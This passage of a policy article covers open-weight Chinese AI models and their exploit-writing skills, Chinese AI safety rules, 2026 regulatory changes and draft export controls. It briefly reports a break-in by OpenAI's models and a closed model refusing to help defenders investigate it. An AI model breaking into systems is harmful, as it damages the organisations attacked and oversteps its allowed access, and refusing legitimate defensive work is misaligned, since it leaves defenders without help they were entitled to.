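Openness also has safety advantages. Anyone can test an open model without its maker's permission, and researchers can study the calculations inside it, which outsiders can't do with Claude or GPT. Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models, a closed US model refused to help, so the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It is hard to block attackers without also blocking defenders, because both ask about the same flaws. However, if a researcher finds a dangerous weakness in an open model, the developer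 can publish a corrected version but can't stop people from keeping the old one.

The harm an open release adds also depends on what attackers and defenders already have. GLM-5.3 came about four months after Mythos Preview, which it roughly matched at writing exploits. In those months, organisations with access to Mythos could look for flaws in their software and fix them. The Chinese lag therefore makes open releases safer than they would be at the frontier. If a Chinese lab took the lead and kept publishing its weights, attackers and defenders would get each new ability on the same day.

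### What Chinese law requires before release

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company usually has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the technical standard for the assessment, the company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

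These rules are stricter than anything a US company faces before releasing a chatbot, but they mostly control content. The standard's list of risks begins with threats to the political system and includes discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass by avoiding politics and still be able to break into a company's network. The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they hardly affect a foreign developer who downloads the weights. People close to the regulators told Asia Society that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that misuse for chemical or biological weapons gets comparatively little attention.

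### What changed in 2026

New rules on human-like AI services had the most immediate effect. They require a security assessment when a service launches and again when it reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*. The service must also show people a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Trivium China reported in *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) that Alibaba and ByteDance took agent features in Qwen and Doubao offline in July while they worked out how to comply. Chinese regulators can evidently get large companies to withdraw a product quickly, though in this case the concern was emotional dependence rather than catastrophic risk.

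Officials have also begun to talk about loss of control. Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July contained his first known reference to it as a risk specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She doubts this means that China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad. In September, Concordia AI reported that the internet regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that a standards body had issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0 had already reflected growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The framework is non-binding guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January mentions AI but gives developers no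 new duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 16 October that come closer to limiting dangerous capabilities. The draft covers 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports.

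The draft exempts access through APIs, websites and apps. This exemption is consistent with a safety purpose, because the developer still runs the model and can block a user. It is equally consistent with the main purpose being to keep Chinese technology from rivals. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, so the rules would not restrict GLM-5.3.

Beijing doesn't seem to be planning a general ban on open weights. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers from this that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. The draft export list would also simplify licences for open-source exports. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that companies have had to register certain transfers abroad since the day the draft was published,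 and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. The final list may determine whether Zhipu could publish another model with hacking skills like GLM-5.3's.
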